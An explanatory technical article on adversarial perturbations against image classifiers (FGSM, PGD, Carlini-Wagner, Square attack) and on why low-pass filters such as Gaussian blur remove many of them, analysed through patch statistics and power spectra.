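# Why low-pass filtering removes many adversarial perturbations from natural images

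## Adversarial perturbations, spatial frequency and smoothing filters

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an image, computed to make an image classifier mislabel it. In photographs, the change is often too slight for a person to notice. Christian Szegedy and colleagues first demonstrated such perturbations in 2013. The classifier is usually a neural network that takes a photograph's pixel values and returns a probability for each label on a fixed list, typically 1,000 labels for networks trained on ImageNet, a large public collection of labelled photographs. A low-pass filter, most commonly a blur, weakens an image's fine detail and keeps its broad shading. It also restores the correct label for many attacked photographs.

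*A study of the effect of JPG compression on adversarial images* (Dziugaite, Ghahramani and Roy, 2016) describes an ImageNet photograph of an agama, a kind of lizard, that the OverFeat network labelled correctly with probability 0.99. After a perturbation of 1/255 of the pixel range, the smallest step an 8-bit image file can record, the network gave "rock crab" a probability of 0.93 and "agama" 0.00006. Saving the altered picture as a JPEG brought "agama" back to 0.96. Like a blur, JPEG compression discards mostly fine detail, and *The Effects of JPEG and JPEG2000 Compression on Attacks using Adversarial Examples* (2018) attributes such recoveries mainly to the loss of high-frequency content. *Developing and Defeating Adversarial Examples* (2020) reports a similar recovery using a Gaussian blur on input to an object detector. The attack reduced the detector's confidence on a photograph of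 a person from 0.99 to 0.0, and a 3×3-pixel blur restored it to 0.99.

Single pictures are weak evidence, and *Generative Adversarial Perturbations* (2017) reports that a slight blur undid only 8% of a set of iterative perturbations sixteen times as large as the agama's. The recoveries still need explaining, because the attacker tunes the perturbation to one network and one photograph, while the blur is the same for every picture and uses no information about the attack. Why should it remove the perturbation and leave enough of the lizard for the network to recognise?

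### Perturbation, budget and norm

Write x for the original image and x′ for the attacked copy. The perturbation is the difference between them, pixel value by pixel value:

δ = x′ − x

Cha, Ko and colleagues (2021), in *NCIS*, use the same definition and call δ "adversarial noise". The name is slightly misleading because δ need not be random.

Papers on adversarial perturbations often measure their size with the L∞ or L2 norm. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, define both for pixel values from 0 to 1. The L∞ norm is the largest change to any pixel value, max |δᵢ|. The L2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, √(Σ δᵢ²).

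Two perturbations with similar L2 norms can have very different L∞ norms. A photograph cropped to 221×221 pixels, the input size for OverFeat, has 146,523 colour values. Changing each by 1/255 gives an L2 norm of about 1.5 and an L∞ norm of about 0.004. Flipping two colour values from one extreme to the other gives nearly the same L2 norm, 1.4, but an L∞ norm of 1. An attacker can therefore concentrate the change in a few values under an L2 limit, but has to spread it thinly under an L∞ limit.

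The budget, ε, is the largest perturbation the attacker may use. Most ImageNet experiments on smoothing measure it in the L∞ norm and set it between 1/255 and 16/255. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) justify this kind of limit by arguing that 8-bit images discard differences smaller than 1/255 of the range, so a classifier should not change its answer because of them.

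### How an attacker computes the perturbation

Goodfellow and colleagues also introduced the simplest of the common attacks, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). The attacker runs the photograph through the network and computes the loss, a number that grows as the probability of the correct label y shrinks. Backpropagation, the same routine that trains networks, then gives the gradient: for each pixel value, how fast the loss would rise if that value rose. The attacker throws away the magnitudes, keeps the signs, and moves every value by ε in the direction that raises the loss:

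x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(x, y))

The perturbation is thus a pattern of +ε and −ε over the whole image, except for a few values that may stay unchanged because the gradient is zero or the pixel is already at its limit.

The damage done by such a faint pattern is easiest to understand in a linear model, which multiplies each of n pixel values by a weight and adds up the products. If the weights have average magnitude m, the sign pattern shifts the total by ε · m · n. With 146,523 values and ε at 1/255, the shift is about 575m, though no value has moved by more than one level of brightness. This is the largest shift possible within the L∞ budget for a linear model, but the sign pattern approximates the worst case for a deep network, because the gradient changes as the image changes.

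Projected gradient descent (PGD) deals with that by taking many small steps and recomputing the gradient at each one. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made it the usual test of a defence, and *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) still describes it as the standard benchmark attack. Under an L∞ budget it runs as follows:

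1. Start from a random point within the budget around the original image.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current image, and move every pixel value by a small step α in the direction of its sign.
3. Project: wherever a value has strayed further than ε from the original, set it back to the limit.
4. Repeat the gradient step and the projection a fixed number of times.

FGSM is the special case of PGD with one step of length ε from the original image. Cha and colleagues use ten steps of 1.6/255 with a budget of 16/255, which is just enough to move a pixel value from its starting brightness to the edge of the budget if the gradient's sign never flips. Because signs do flip, a PGD perturbation can also contain values between −ε and +ε. The library *Torchattacks* (2020) also offers the attack under the L2 norm, where projection scales the whole perturbation down until its length is within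 the budget.

Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from up to 100,000 random starting points on single images from MNIST and CIFAR-10, two sets of very small pictures. The runs ended at nearly the same loss but at widely separated points, and the angles between those points were close to 90°. An image therefore has many adversarial perturbations, with almost no pixel-by-pixel resemblance to one another.

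Carlini and Wagner turn the problem round. FGSM and PGD fix the size and raise the loss, whereas their L2 attack fixes the outcome and looks for the smallest change that produces it. The attacker minimises

‖δ‖₂² + c · f(x + δ)

where f compares the network's raw scores before it converts them to probabilities. In the basic version f is the highest score among the other labels minus the score of the label the attacker wants, or zero once the wanted label leads. The constant c sets the exchange rate between the two terms. If c is too low, the image barely changes and the attack fails; if it is too high, the perturbation comes out larger than it need be. So the attacker finds the smallest workable c by binary search, running a full round of gradient descent at each trial value. To keep every pixel value between 0 and 1, Carlini and Wagner write it as ½(tanh w + 1) and search over w, which may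 take any value.

Their version aims at one chosen wrong label, while *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (2018) describes the variant that accepts any wrong label. Neither version has a fixed budget, and the size of the perturbation differs from photograph to photograph. At the default setting, the wrong label scores only slightly higher than the next-highest label.

### Spatial frequency and the power spectrum

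Spatial frequency is how fast brightness varies across an image. A clear sky is almost entirely low-frequency, while gravel has a lot of high-frequency detail. The Fourier transform makes this precise by writing an image as a sum of waves, each with its own frequency, direction, strength and offset. The inverse transform rebuilds the image exactly. The power spectrum gives the squared strength of each wave, which shows how the image's energy is divided among frequencies.

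A row of four pixels is enough to show the arithmetic. Let the original row be 8, 8, 4, 4, a bright half next to a dark half, and let the perturbation be +1, −1, +1, −1. Frequency 0 is the plain sum of the values, frequency 1 is one full wave across the row, and frequency 2 is the fastest alternation that four pixels can carry. (The transform also returns a mirror image of frequency 1, which the table adds in.)

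| Row | Pixel values | Power at frequency 0 | Power at frequency 1 | Power at frequency 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 8, 8, 4, 4 | 576 | 64 | 0 |
| Perturbation | +1, −1, +1, −1 | 0 | 0 | 16 |
| Attacked | 9, 7, 5, 3 | 576 | 64 | 16 |

The last entry comes from squaring 9 − 7 + 5 − 3 = 4. Setting the frequency-2 component of the attacked row to zero and transforming back gives the original row, 8, 8, 4, 4. In *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019) define a low-pass filter for whole images the same way. The filter keeps a square block of the lowest frequencies, sets everything else to zero, and inverts the transform.

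Unlike this row, real photographs have edges and texture at high frequencies, and a perturbation may have energy at low ones. But the energy of photographs is mostly at low frequencies, as Yin and colleagues found by averaging over the CIFAR-10 test images, while random Gaussian noise is spread evenly over all frequencies. A low-pass filter therefore removes a larger share of such noise than of the photograph. Whether the same is true of an adversarial perturbation depends on which frequencies contain its energy, which has to be measured.

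The discrete cosine transform also splits an image into spatial frequencies, but it uses only cosine waves, so all its coefficients are real numbers. JPEG compression applies it to blocks of 8×8 pixels and then rounds the coefficients, typically most coarsely at high frequencies, where many become zero. The agama's recovery after JPEG compression therefore belongs with the recoveries after blurring, which also reduces high frequencies.

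### Mean and Gaussian filters

Most of the experiments smooth the pixels directly, without computing a transform. The operation is convolution. Liang, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Detecting Adversarial Image Examples in Deep Neural Networks with Adaptive Noise Reduction*, write it as

f′(m, n) = Σ w(s, t) · f(m − s, n − t)

where f is the image, f′ the filtered image, and w a small grid of weights, the kernel. In words, each pixel gives way to a weighted sum of itself and its neighbours.

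A 3×3 mean filter gives all nine pixels a weight of 1/9. Li and Li (2016), in *Adversarial Examples Detection in Deep Networks with Convolutional Filter Statistics*, placed this filter in front of a classifier, reasoning that the positive and negative changes would average out. If an FGSM perturbation has five values of +ε and four of −ε in a 3×3 patch, the filter reduces the change at the centre to ε/9. If all nine values are +ε, the change at the centre remains ε.

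Gaussian smoothing weights near pixels more heavily than far ones. A pixel at offset (s, t) from the centre has a weight proportional to exp(−(s² + t²)/2σ²), and the weights are scaled to sum to one. The width σ sets the strength of the blur. Cha and colleagues set σ = (K − 1)/6, where K is the kernel size, so their 5×5 kernel has a σ of two thirds of a pixel. The centre pixel has a weight of about 0.36, the four pixels that share a side with it have 0.12 each, the four diagonal neighbours have 0.04 each, and the sixteen pixels in the outer ring have less than 0.03 in total. Cha and colleagues apply this gentle blur up to seven times in a row.

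Blurring also weakens edges in the image, even in the four-pixel row. If the ends of the row are joined, a filter with weights ¼, ½, ¼ completely removes the alternation of +1 and −1, but it also turns 8, 8, 4, 4 into 7, 7, 5, 5, which halves the contrast of the edge.

Convolution is linear, so a filter G acts on the photograph and on the perturbation separately:

G(x + δ) = G(x) + G(δ)

If G(δ) is close to zero, the blurred attacked image is nearly the same as the blurred original. To label it correctly, the classifier must also recognise the original photograph when it is blurred. Liang and colleagues show one picture that GoogLeNet labels "zebra" with 99.97% confidence before blurring and still with high confidence afterwards.

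### What the attacker knows about the filter

Everything so far assumes that the attacker computed δ on the classifier alone. Liang and colleagues distinguish this filter-unaware attacker (they write "defense-unaware"), who knows the classifier completely but does not know about the filter, from a filter-aware attacker, who knows both. For a classifier g and a filter G, the filter-unaware attacker chooses δ to raise the loss of g(x + δ), and the defender then evaluates g(G(x + δ)). The filter-aware attacker raises the loss of g(G(x + δ)) directly, which is easy with a Gaussian blur because gradients pass through a convolution. The common term "white-box attack" can cover both, so a robust accuracy described as white-box may still come from an attacker who ignored the filter.

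Most of the positive results on smoothing assume an attacker who does not know about the filter. Cha and colleagues defend this assumption as the realistic one because a company that sells image classification over the internet can keep its filter on its own servers, and an intruder able to read it would already have breached the whole service. This is open to dispute as security advice, since *Adversarial Example Defenses* (2017) found on small images that an attacker who accounts for a smoothing filter can defeat it without a larger perturbation. Because the positive results are mostly limited to attackers unaware of the filter, an explanation of why blurring works needs to identify a property of the perturbations that the usual attacks happen to produce on an undefended network. Other perturbations that are just as small and harmful may pass through the blur.

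### The claim in three parts

Cha and colleagues argue that a fixed filter, chosen without reference to the image or the attack, can remove adversarial perturbations because they are small and their local statistics are much the same across images. Within a small patch, the perturbation values average to nearly zero and fall about evenly on either side of it.

The small size of a perturbation does not by itself explain why low-pass filtering removes it. A perturbation that adds ε to every pixel of the photograph has the same L∞ norm as one that alternates between +ε and −ε from pixel to pixel, yet a blur nearly erases the alternation and leaves the uniform shift unchanged. The explanation therefore has to depend on the perturbation's local statistics, unless small perturbations are so fragile that almost any distortion would disrupt them, which is a rival explanation that needs its own test.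 As Yin and colleagues point out, these statistics depend on how the attacker constructs the perturbation, so a regularity found in PGD may not hold for other methods.

The regularity is "input-agnostic" in its local statistics. Patches cut from the perturbation of a lizard image and from that of a zebra image have similar averages and a similar spread. The term does not mean that one perturbation works on every image. A pattern that fools a classifier on most images is called a universal perturbation, and an attacker has to compute it for that purpose. Ordinary FGSM, PGD and Carlini-Wagner perturbations follow the gradient at one photograph, and Mądry and colleagues used restarts to show that even two perturbations of the same image can have almost nothing in common pixel by pixel.

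## The local statistics of a perturbation and how far they depend on the image

The case for a fixed filter rests largely on one measurement by Cha and colleagues. They drew 1,000 photographs at random from the ImageNet training set and ran untargeted L∞ PGD, which accepts any wrong label, on each at budgets of 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16/255. From each of the 5,000 resulting perturbations, they cut 100 patches of K×K pixels at random positions. For all 500,000 patches, they computed the mean of the perturbation values and their skewness, which is zero when the values lie symmetrically about their centre. They repeated this for several patch sizes, and both the means and the skewness cluster around zero.

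Cha, Ko and colleagues (2024), in *Supplementary Materials for NCIS*, report the same result for targeted L∞ PGD, for L2 PGD at budgets from 1 to 5, and for ten iterations of the L2 Carlini-Wagner attack. The L2 attacks matter because they follow the gradient itself and not only its signs. But the L2 PGD result is weaker evidence than it looks, because ten steps of length 1/255 can move an image by an L2 distance of at most 0.04, and the smallest budget was 1. If the attack began at a random point within the budget, as PGD usually does, the perturbations were mostly starting noise, which has small patch means regardless of the classifier. If it began at the original image, it could not reach any of the five budgets, so they made no difference.

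The symmetry also appears in the 125 perturbations of ImageNet photographs that Tabacof and Valle (2015) computed against OverFeat in *Exploring the Space of Adversarial Images*, using an optimiser that looks for the smallest change producing a chosen label. The skewness over each whole perturbation averaged 0.0, with a standard deviation of 0.1. For a convolutional network on MNIST digits, it averaged −0.5 with a standard deviation of 1.6, so the symmetry does not hold for every kind of picture. This is probably because most MNIST pixels are fully black, and the attacker can only make them brighter. The ImageNet perturbations had heavy tails, with a few large changes among many small ones, whereas FGSM changes pixels by +ε or −ε, but both kinds of perturbation can be symmetric.

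### The spread that independent signs would give

"Near zero" needs a scale. No patch mean can exceed ε, so at a budget of 1/255 every patch mean is tiny compared with the pixel range, even if all the values in the patch have the same sign. The useful comparison is with ε itself. Suppose each value is +ε or −ε with equal probability, regardless of its neighbours. The mean of K² such values has an expected value of zero and a standard deviation of

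ε / √(K²) = ε / K

For a 5×5 patch at ε = 16/255, ε/K is 3.2/255, and about three patches in four have a mean within that distance of zero. A spread of patch means well above ε/K would mean that nearby values tend to share a sign, while a spread well below it would mean that they tend to offset one another.

The table gives the root-mean-square size of a 5×5 patch mean for five artificial perturbations, none of which exceeds ε at any pixel.

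| Perturbation | Mean over the whole image | Typical size of a 5×5 patch mean |
|---|---|---|
| +ε everywhere | ε | ε |
| Large blocks, half of them +ε and half −ε | 0 | nearly ε |
| Vertical stripes in a smooth wave, peak ε, repeating every eight pixels | 0 | 0.34ε |
| Independent random signs | about 0 | 0.20ε |
| Checkerboard of +ε and −ε | 0 | 0.04ε |

Averaging a perturbation over many random patches gives nearly the same value as averaging it over the whole image. That value would be near zero for the blocks, the wave, the random signs and the checkerboard, although a blur removes a very different share of each. The spread of the individual patch means distinguishes these cases.

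Cha and colleagues plot the whole distribution of patch means but give no standard deviation for it, either there or in the 2024 conference version, so the reader cannot convert "almost zero" into a multiple of ε/K. The plots also appear to pool the five budgets. Patches from the 1/255 perturbations cannot have means beyond ±1/255, so they fall near the middle of the histogram whatever the signs of their values. The skewness adds little for perturbations made of +ε and −ε, because the patch mean already determines it. If a share p of the values in a patch is positive, the mean is ε(2p − 1) and the skewness is (1 − 2p)/√(p(1 − p)).

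ε overstates the typical pixel change in some PGD perturbations, because not all their values reach that limit. *A Mimetic Detector for Adversarial Image Perturbations* (Corbino, 2026) gives some idea of the shortfall, though only for one photograph of peppers. Its detector divides the energy of the differences between neighbouring pixels by the energy of the pixel values. At ε = 16/255, FGSM raised this ratio from 0.023 to 0.094, while PGD with twenty steps raised it only to 0.045. A smooth wave of the same amplitude hardly changed it. Corbino attributes the gap between the attacks to PGD leaving some values short of ε. If that is the whole reason, the typical PGD change was a little over half of ε, and the baseline for its patch means shrinks in proportion.

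Under an L2 penalty, many patches may have a mean near zero because the attack hardly changed them, rather than because positive and negative changes cancel. *Interpreting Adversarial Examples by Activation Promotion and Suppression* (2019), a study of 5,000 adversarial ImageNet images, notes that iterated sign steps change every pixel, whereas attacks with L1 or L2 penalties often produce sparser and less even perturbations. A fairer test would divide each patch mean by the root-mean-square change within the same patch. If the values have independent random signs, this ratio has a spread of 1/K, whatever the attack or budget.

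### Why gradient steps tend to balance within a patch

Cha and colleagues call the regularity "somewhat surprising", given the complex optimisation that produces it. Part of the explanation probably lies in the classifier's first layer. A convolutional network begins by sliding small grids of weights, its filters, across the photograph. Many of the filters that such networks learn respond to edges and ignore uniform brightness, which requires positive and negative weights that add up to about zero. Backpropagation carries the gradient back through the same weights, so the gradient at pixel p is

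∂L/∂x(p) = Σ_f Σ_q w_f(p − q) · g_f(q)

where w_f is the grid of weights for filter f, and g_f(q) is the rate at which the loss rises with that filter's output at position q. In words, the gradient is a sum of many overlapping copies of the filters, each multiplied by its own g. A copy whose weights sum to zero adds nothing to the mean of any patch that contains the whole copy. Only copies that straddle the patch's border contribute.

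The number of straddling copies grows in proportion to the patch's side length K, while the number of pixels grows as K². If the copies contribute independently, the spread of the gradient's patch means falls as √K/K², or 1/K^1.5, compared with 1/K for independent pixels. Positive and negative gradient values in large patches should then cancel more completely than random signs would.

This is a derivation rather than a measurement, and it has gaps. The first-layer filters of ResNet-152, the classifier in many of the experiments by Cha and colleagues, are seven pixels wide. A 5×5 patch cannot contain a whole filter, so the argument does not cover patches of that size. Some filters respond to plain colour, and their weights need not sum to zero. An L∞ attacker also keeps only the signs of the gradient. If a 3×3 patch has one gradient value of +8 and eight of −1, the mean gradient is zero,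 but a sign step produces one +ε and eight −ε, for a patch mean of −7ε/9. The signs balance only if positive and negative values are about equally common, which zero-sum filters do not ensure. Cha and colleagues found low skewness in Carlini-Wagner perturbations, which come from raw gradients, and this is indirect evidence that the values are usually symmetric enough.

Measured loss gradients, however, appear to be correlated over short distances. In *Prior Convictions*, Ilyas, Engstrom and Mądry (2018) took the loss gradients of 5,000 ImageNet images, replaced the values in each k×k tile with their average, and measured the cosine similarity between the result and the original gradient (1 for vectors in the same direction, 0 for perpendicular ones). If the values were independent, the similarity would be about 1/k, or 0.1 for tiles ten pixels wide. They report that it stays relatively high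 even for large tiles, and conclude that nearby pixels tend to have similar gradients. If the signs behave the same way, patch means should be somewhat larger than ε/K.

In *Adversarially Robust Training through Structured Gradient Regularization*, Roth, Nowozin and colleagues (2018) studied perturbations only on the small images of CIFAR-10. They attacked every test image with FGSM, PGD and DeepFool, which looks for a small step across the boundary between two labels, and computed the covariance between perturbation values at different pixels. This covariance fell away within a very short distance, much faster than the covariance between pixel values in the images themselves. FGSM and PGD gave almost identical results.

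Correlation over such short distances weakens the cancellation but doesn't stop it. Suppose each value has a correlation of 0.2 with its four nearest neighbours and none with any other pixel. In a large patch, the variance of the mean rises by a factor of 1 + 4 × 0.2 = 1.8, so its spread is about 1.3 times ε/K and still shrinks as the patch grows. A correlation of this size could easily go unnoticed in plots like those of Cha and colleagues. A patch can average to nearly zero even if its pixels aren't independent, as long as the correlation between them disappears over distances much shorter than the patch.

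### Attacks that build perturbations from blocks

The Square attack is a random search that uses no gradients. It tries changes in square regions of the image and keeps those that help fool the classifier. Cha and colleagues found that the mean of its perturbations over the entire image was almost zero, but their pictures of the same perturbations show clear structure, whereas PGD leaves fine noise. Inside a block where every value is +ε, a 5×5 patch has a mean of ε, five times the baseline for independent signs. Cha and colleagues suggest that this structure is why simpler transformations such as JPEG compression work better than smoothing against the Square attack, and they list it among the limitations of their method.

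Ilyas and colleagues used their finding about tiles to build another attack of this kind. Their attacker cannot see the gradient, so it submits altered images and uses the resulting losses to estimate it. Estimating one value per tile instead of one per pixel greatly reduces the number of values to estimate. With a limit of 10,000 queries per image, this cut the L∞ attack's failure rate on the Inception v3 network from 11.6% to 4.6%. Each step of the attack is constant across a tile, so the changes it makes to pixels within a tile do not cancel each other.

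A perturbation can therefore fool an ImageNet classifier even if its positive and negative changes don't cancel out within small patches. Such cancellation is typical of attacks that follow the network's gradient pixel by pixel, and the older experiments on smoothing mostly used those attacks.

### How much of the pattern belongs to the image

Patch statistics don't show how much of a perturbation's pattern is shared between images. Roth and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 by averaging perturbations across images at each pixel. The mean squared perturbation was typically about a thousand times the square of the mean perturbation, so the shared part was roughly a thirtieth of the size of an individual perturbation.

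This average is taken across images at one pixel, whereas a patch mean is taken across pixels in one image. If one is zero, the other need not be. For example, if half of the perturbations raised every pixel by ε and the other half lowered every pixel by ε, the average across images would be zero, but each patch mean would be ε or −ε.

In *ROOM*, Guesmi, Khasawneh and colleagues (2022) ran targeted PGD on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet and computed the correlation between pairs of perturbations. On all three datasets, pairs that shared both the true class and the target class had more in common than other pairs. This may be because turning one class into another requires some of the same changes each time.

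Guesmi and colleagues then used a stored perturbation as the starting point for attacks on new images. They chose the one that correlated best with others for the same pair of classes. On ImageNet, with a VGG-19 network, a budget of 0.03 and steps of 2/255, the classifier's accuracy was as follows:

| PGD steps | Start from the original image | Start from random noise | Start from the stored perturbation |
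|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 71.9% | 55.6% |
| 3 | 34.4% | 28.1% | 20.9% |
| 5 | 15.6% | 12.5% | 8.4% |
| 20 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The stored perturbation clearly helps, but some of its advantage after one step may come from size alone. A single step of 2/255 from the original image uses only about a quarter of the budget, while the stored perturbation may already use all of it. The random start is a better comparison, and the stored perturbation still beats it by 16 percentage points. After twenty steps along the gradient at the new image, starting from the stored perturbation no longer gives an advantage. So the pattern is mostly specific to the image, with a weaker component specific to the pair of classes.

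### Universal perturbations and Fourier waves

Seyed-Mohsen Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues showed in 2016 that an attacker can also compute a single perturbation that works on nearly all images. They went through a set of images one by one, adjusting the perturbation until it fooled the classifier on the desired share of them. Tsuzuku and Sato (2018) report in *On the Structural Sensitivity of Deep Convolutional Networks* that such universal perturbations changed more than 80% of the predictions of various ImageNet networks and partly transferred to networks with a different architecture.

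Tsuzuku and Sato trace this to the way convolution treats waves. A stack of convolutional layers with no nonlinear steps between them is linear, so a perturbation δ changes its output in the same way for every image. The same direction is therefore the most damaging for all images. If the edges of the image wrap around, a convolution also preserves a wave's spatial frequency and changes only its strength and offset. Tsuzuku and Sato prove that the input the stack amplifies most can be a single Fourier wave, with its own weighting for each colour channel. This remains true with batch normalisation and with skip connections, which add a layer's input to its output. Layers that shrink the image mix a few frequencies, so the worst direction for a stack containing them is a combination of a few waves.

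Tsuzuku and Sato acknowledge that the linear approximation may fail for real classifiers, which have nonlinear steps, so they tested the idea directly with an attack that adds the same wave to every image. The attacker only has to choose the wave's frequency, which is specified by two whole numbers, and can find a good one by trying candidates and checking whether the predicted label changes. On ResNet-50, DenseNet, VGG16 and GoogLeNet, a single wave changed around 40% of predictions at a perturbation size of 10/255 and around 70% at 20/255. The image-specific attacks that Guesmi and colleagues ran on VGG-19 reduced accuracy to zero at about 8/255. The two measures differ, since a changed prediction is not always a new error, but fitting the perturbation to the image evidently makes it far more effective for its size.

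A wave that completes a whole number of cycles averages to zero over the image, but its patch means depend on its frequency. A wave that repeats every two pixels nearly cancels within a 5×5 patch, while one that repeats every eight pixels has patch means about 2.4 times as large as random signs of the same energy would give. By choosing the frequency, an attacker can therefore control how much of the pattern a given blur will leave, even if the pattern doesn't depend on the photograph. In tests by Tsuzuku and Sato, the most damaging frequencies were neither the highest nor the lowest.

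## What a smoothing filter does to the perturbation and to the image

Cha and colleagues get from small patch means to a working filter in one line of algebra. Let k be the grid of weights of the Gaussian filter G, and let ⊗ stand for convolution. Then

G(x′) = G(x) + δ ⊗ k ≈ G(x)

The equality holds for any perturbation, but the approximation holds only if the smoothed perturbation, δ ⊗ k, is close to zero. Cha and colleagues infer that it is from the near-zero mean and symmetry of the patches, and from the kernel, which is symmetric and has no negative weights.

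A symmetric distribution of perturbation values and a symmetric kernel do not guarantee that smoothing cancels the perturbation. The first means only that positive and negative values balance, wherever in the patch they lie, and the second that pixels at opposite positions have equal weight. Suppose the perturbation is +ε at each of the inner 3×3 pixels of a 5×5 patch, and the ring of sixteen around them has three values of +ε, twelve of −ε and one of zero. The patch then has twelve positive and twelve negative values, so its mean and skewness are both exactly zero. But a 5×5 Gaussian with σ = 2/3 puts 97% of its weight on the inner nine pixels, so its output at the centre is at least 0.94ε.

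The perturbation's positive and negative changes therefore have to cancel over the two or three pixels where the kernel has nearly all its weight, not just somewhere within the patch. This has to happen almost everywhere in the image.

### Independent signs at a budget of 16/255

If the perturbation has independent random signs, a filter with weights w leaves a standard deviation of

ε · √(Σ w²)

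For the 3×3 mean filter, the spread of the filtered perturbation is ε/3, the same as the spread of 3×3 patch means. For the 5×5 Gaussian, the squared weights sum to about 0.188, whose square root is 0.43, so the spread is about 0.43ε. The table gives the results at the largest budget that Cha and colleagues used. They don't report these figures, which follow from the filter weights and the assumption of independent signs.

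| Filter | Share of the standard deviation left | Amount left at ε = 16/255 |
|---|---|---|
| 3×3 mean | 33% | 5.3/255 |
| 5×5 Gaussian, one pass | 43% | 6.9/255 |
| 5×5 Gaussian, two passes | 30% | 4.8/255 |
| 5×5 Gaussian, seven passes | 16% | 2.6/255 |

The Gaussian has the larger grid but removes less in a single pass because its weights are very uneven. It suppresses independent noise only as well as an unweighted average of about five pixels.

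As Cha and colleagues expect, each further pass removes more of the perturbation, because patches of the smoothed perturbation still have a mean of zero. But the effect shrinks quickly. The first pass removes 57% of the standard deviation, while the seventh removes only about 7% of what the sixth left. Each pass makes neighbouring values more alike, so the next pass has less to cancel.

Repeated Gaussian blurs equal a single wider blur whose variance is the sum of theirs. Lindeberg (2023), in *Discrete approximations of Gaussian smoothing and Gaussian derivatives*, describes this as one of the defining features of Gaussian smoothing. Seven passes at σ = 2/3 therefore act like one pass at about 1.76 pixels. Lindeberg also warns that a kernel made by sampling the Gaussian curve at pixel positions approximates it well only when σ is above about 0.75 or 1. At 2/3 the error barely matters for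 independent noise, since one pass of the sampled kernel leaves 43% of it and the ideal curve would leave 42%. The error matters more for the finest detail, since one pass leaves 5% of a pixel-by-pixel checkerboard, about four times what the ideal curve would leave.

The remaining perturbation of 2.6/255 could still be large enough to fool the classifier, since 1/255 was enough to make it label the agama a rock crab. But the effect depends on how each pixel's change matches the classifier's sensitivity at that pixel, and blurring disturbs this match as well as shrinking the change.

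A linear model gives an estimate of how much blurring weakens an attack. Suppose the model's weights are independent from pixel to pixel and equally likely to be positive or negative, and the attacker has matched the sign of every weight. After blurring, each pixel keeps a fraction of its own change equal to the kernel's centre weight. It also receives parts of its neighbours' changes, but these are unrelated to its own weight in the model and cancel on average. The harmful shift in the model's output therefore falls to that same fraction of its original size, which is 36% after one pass and about 5% after seven. After seven passes, an attack at 16/255 does about as much damage as an unfiltered one at 0.8/255. Real networks aren't linear and their gradients are correlated over short distances, so this is only a rough guide, but it suggests that the standard deviation understates the blur's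 effect.

### Stripes, checkerboards and correlation

If the random signs are replaced with vertical stripes whose brightness follows a smooth wave with a period of 16 pixels, the blur barely changes the pattern. This is true even though the wave has a mean of zero over a full period and is positive exactly as often as it is negative.

Since a convolution changes only a wave's strength and offset, its effect on stripes with a period of p pixels is easy to calculate. One pass of this kernel multiplies their strength by

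H(p) = 0.598 + 0.388 cos(2π/p) + 0.013 cos(4π/p)

and seven passes multiply it by H(p)⁷. At p = 16, H is 0.967, and its seventh power is 0.79.

| Pattern | Left after one pass | Left after seven passes |
|---|---|---|
| Stripes, period 32 pixels | 99% | 94% |
| Stripes, period 16 pixels | 97% | 79% |
| Stripes, period 8 pixels | 87% | 39% |
| Stripes, period 4 pixels | 58% | 2% |
| Stripes, period 2 pixels | 22% | 0.003% |
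| Checkerboard | 5% | less than a billionth |
| Independent random signs | 43% | 16% |

The 16-pixel stripes start with a peak of 16/255 and still reach 12.6/255 after seven passes of the filter. The averages of their 5×5 patches are centred on zero, but are typically three times as large in magnitude as those of a perturbation with random signs.

The table's last row fits the same rule as the others. Random signs contain waves of every frequency in equal measure, and the 16% that survives is mostly their slow part. For any perturbation, the energy left after filtering is

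Σ |H(f)|² · P(f)

where P(f) is the perturbation's power at frequency f and H(f) is the factor by which the filter multiplies a wave of that frequency. Simoncelli and Olshausen (2001), in *Natural Image Statistics and Neural Representation*, explain how P relates to the pixels. If the correlation between two pixels depends only on their relative position, then the power spectrum gives the variance of each Fourier wave. It records the same information as the correlations between pixels at every distance.

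The correlation between neighbouring pixels determines how much the filter removes, and skewness does not appear in the formula. Suppose each value is +ε with probability 0.1 and −ε/9 with probability 0.9, independently of the others. This distribution has zero mean and is strongly lopsided, yet one pass leaves 43% of the standard deviation, the same as for independent symmetric signs. The 16-pixel stripes are symmetric, and one pass leaves 97% of them. So the low skewness that Cha and colleagues measured is a real regularity, but it doesn't help explain why a linear filter works.

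With the correlation of 0.2 between nearest neighbours from the earlier example, seven passes leave 21% of the perturbation's standard deviation, compared with 16% when the pixels are independent. If the correlation is −0.2, so that neighbours tend to offset each other, seven passes leave 8%. PGD perturbations are probably not far from the independent case, since Yin and colleagues found that the energy of these perturbations is spread about evenly over all frequencies for a normally trained network.

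The Square attack's block-like perturbations are a real counterpart to the stripes. Seven passes of the filter leave the middle of a 16-pixel block of +ε almost unchanged.

### Why the photograph loses less

The same formula applies to the photograph, with the photograph's power spectrum in place of P. Researchers have measured the power spectra of images since the 1950s, originally for television. Simoncelli and Olshausen summarise the measurements as a power law, in which power varies with frequency f as 1/fᵖ, with p usually near 2. A wave with twice the frequency therefore has about a quarter of the power.

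For *The statistics of natural images* (1994), Ruderman photographed woods in New Jersey with two lenses and found a power law with an exponent of 1.81 over nearly 2.5 orders of magnitude in frequency. Pictures of beaches gave an exponent of about 2.3. The exponent depends very little on how the pixels are processed. *DNNs, Dataset Statistics, and Correlation Functions* (2025) reports that when Ruderman converted the grey-scale pictures to pure black and white, the exponent changed by only 0.01.

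The power law also holds for ImageNet, the collection used in most experiments on smoothing. Zeng, Lu and Borji fitted it to ImageNet photographs cropped to 128×128 pixels in *Statistics of deep generated images* (2017). Averaged over 12,800 images, the exponents were 1.97 for one direction and 1.95 for the other.

The power of each wave in a photograph falls with the square of its frequency, but an image can contain many more fast waves than slow ones. These two effects cancel, so each octave, or doubling of frequency, holds about the same total energy. A photograph 224 pixels wide spans nearly seven octaves, so the finest one, with periods of two to four pixels, holds only about a seventh of the energy. In a perturbation made of independent random signs, every wave has equal power, and the finest octave holds about three quarters of the energy. The blur weakens that octave most, so it removes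 a much larger share of the perturbation's energy than of the photograph's.

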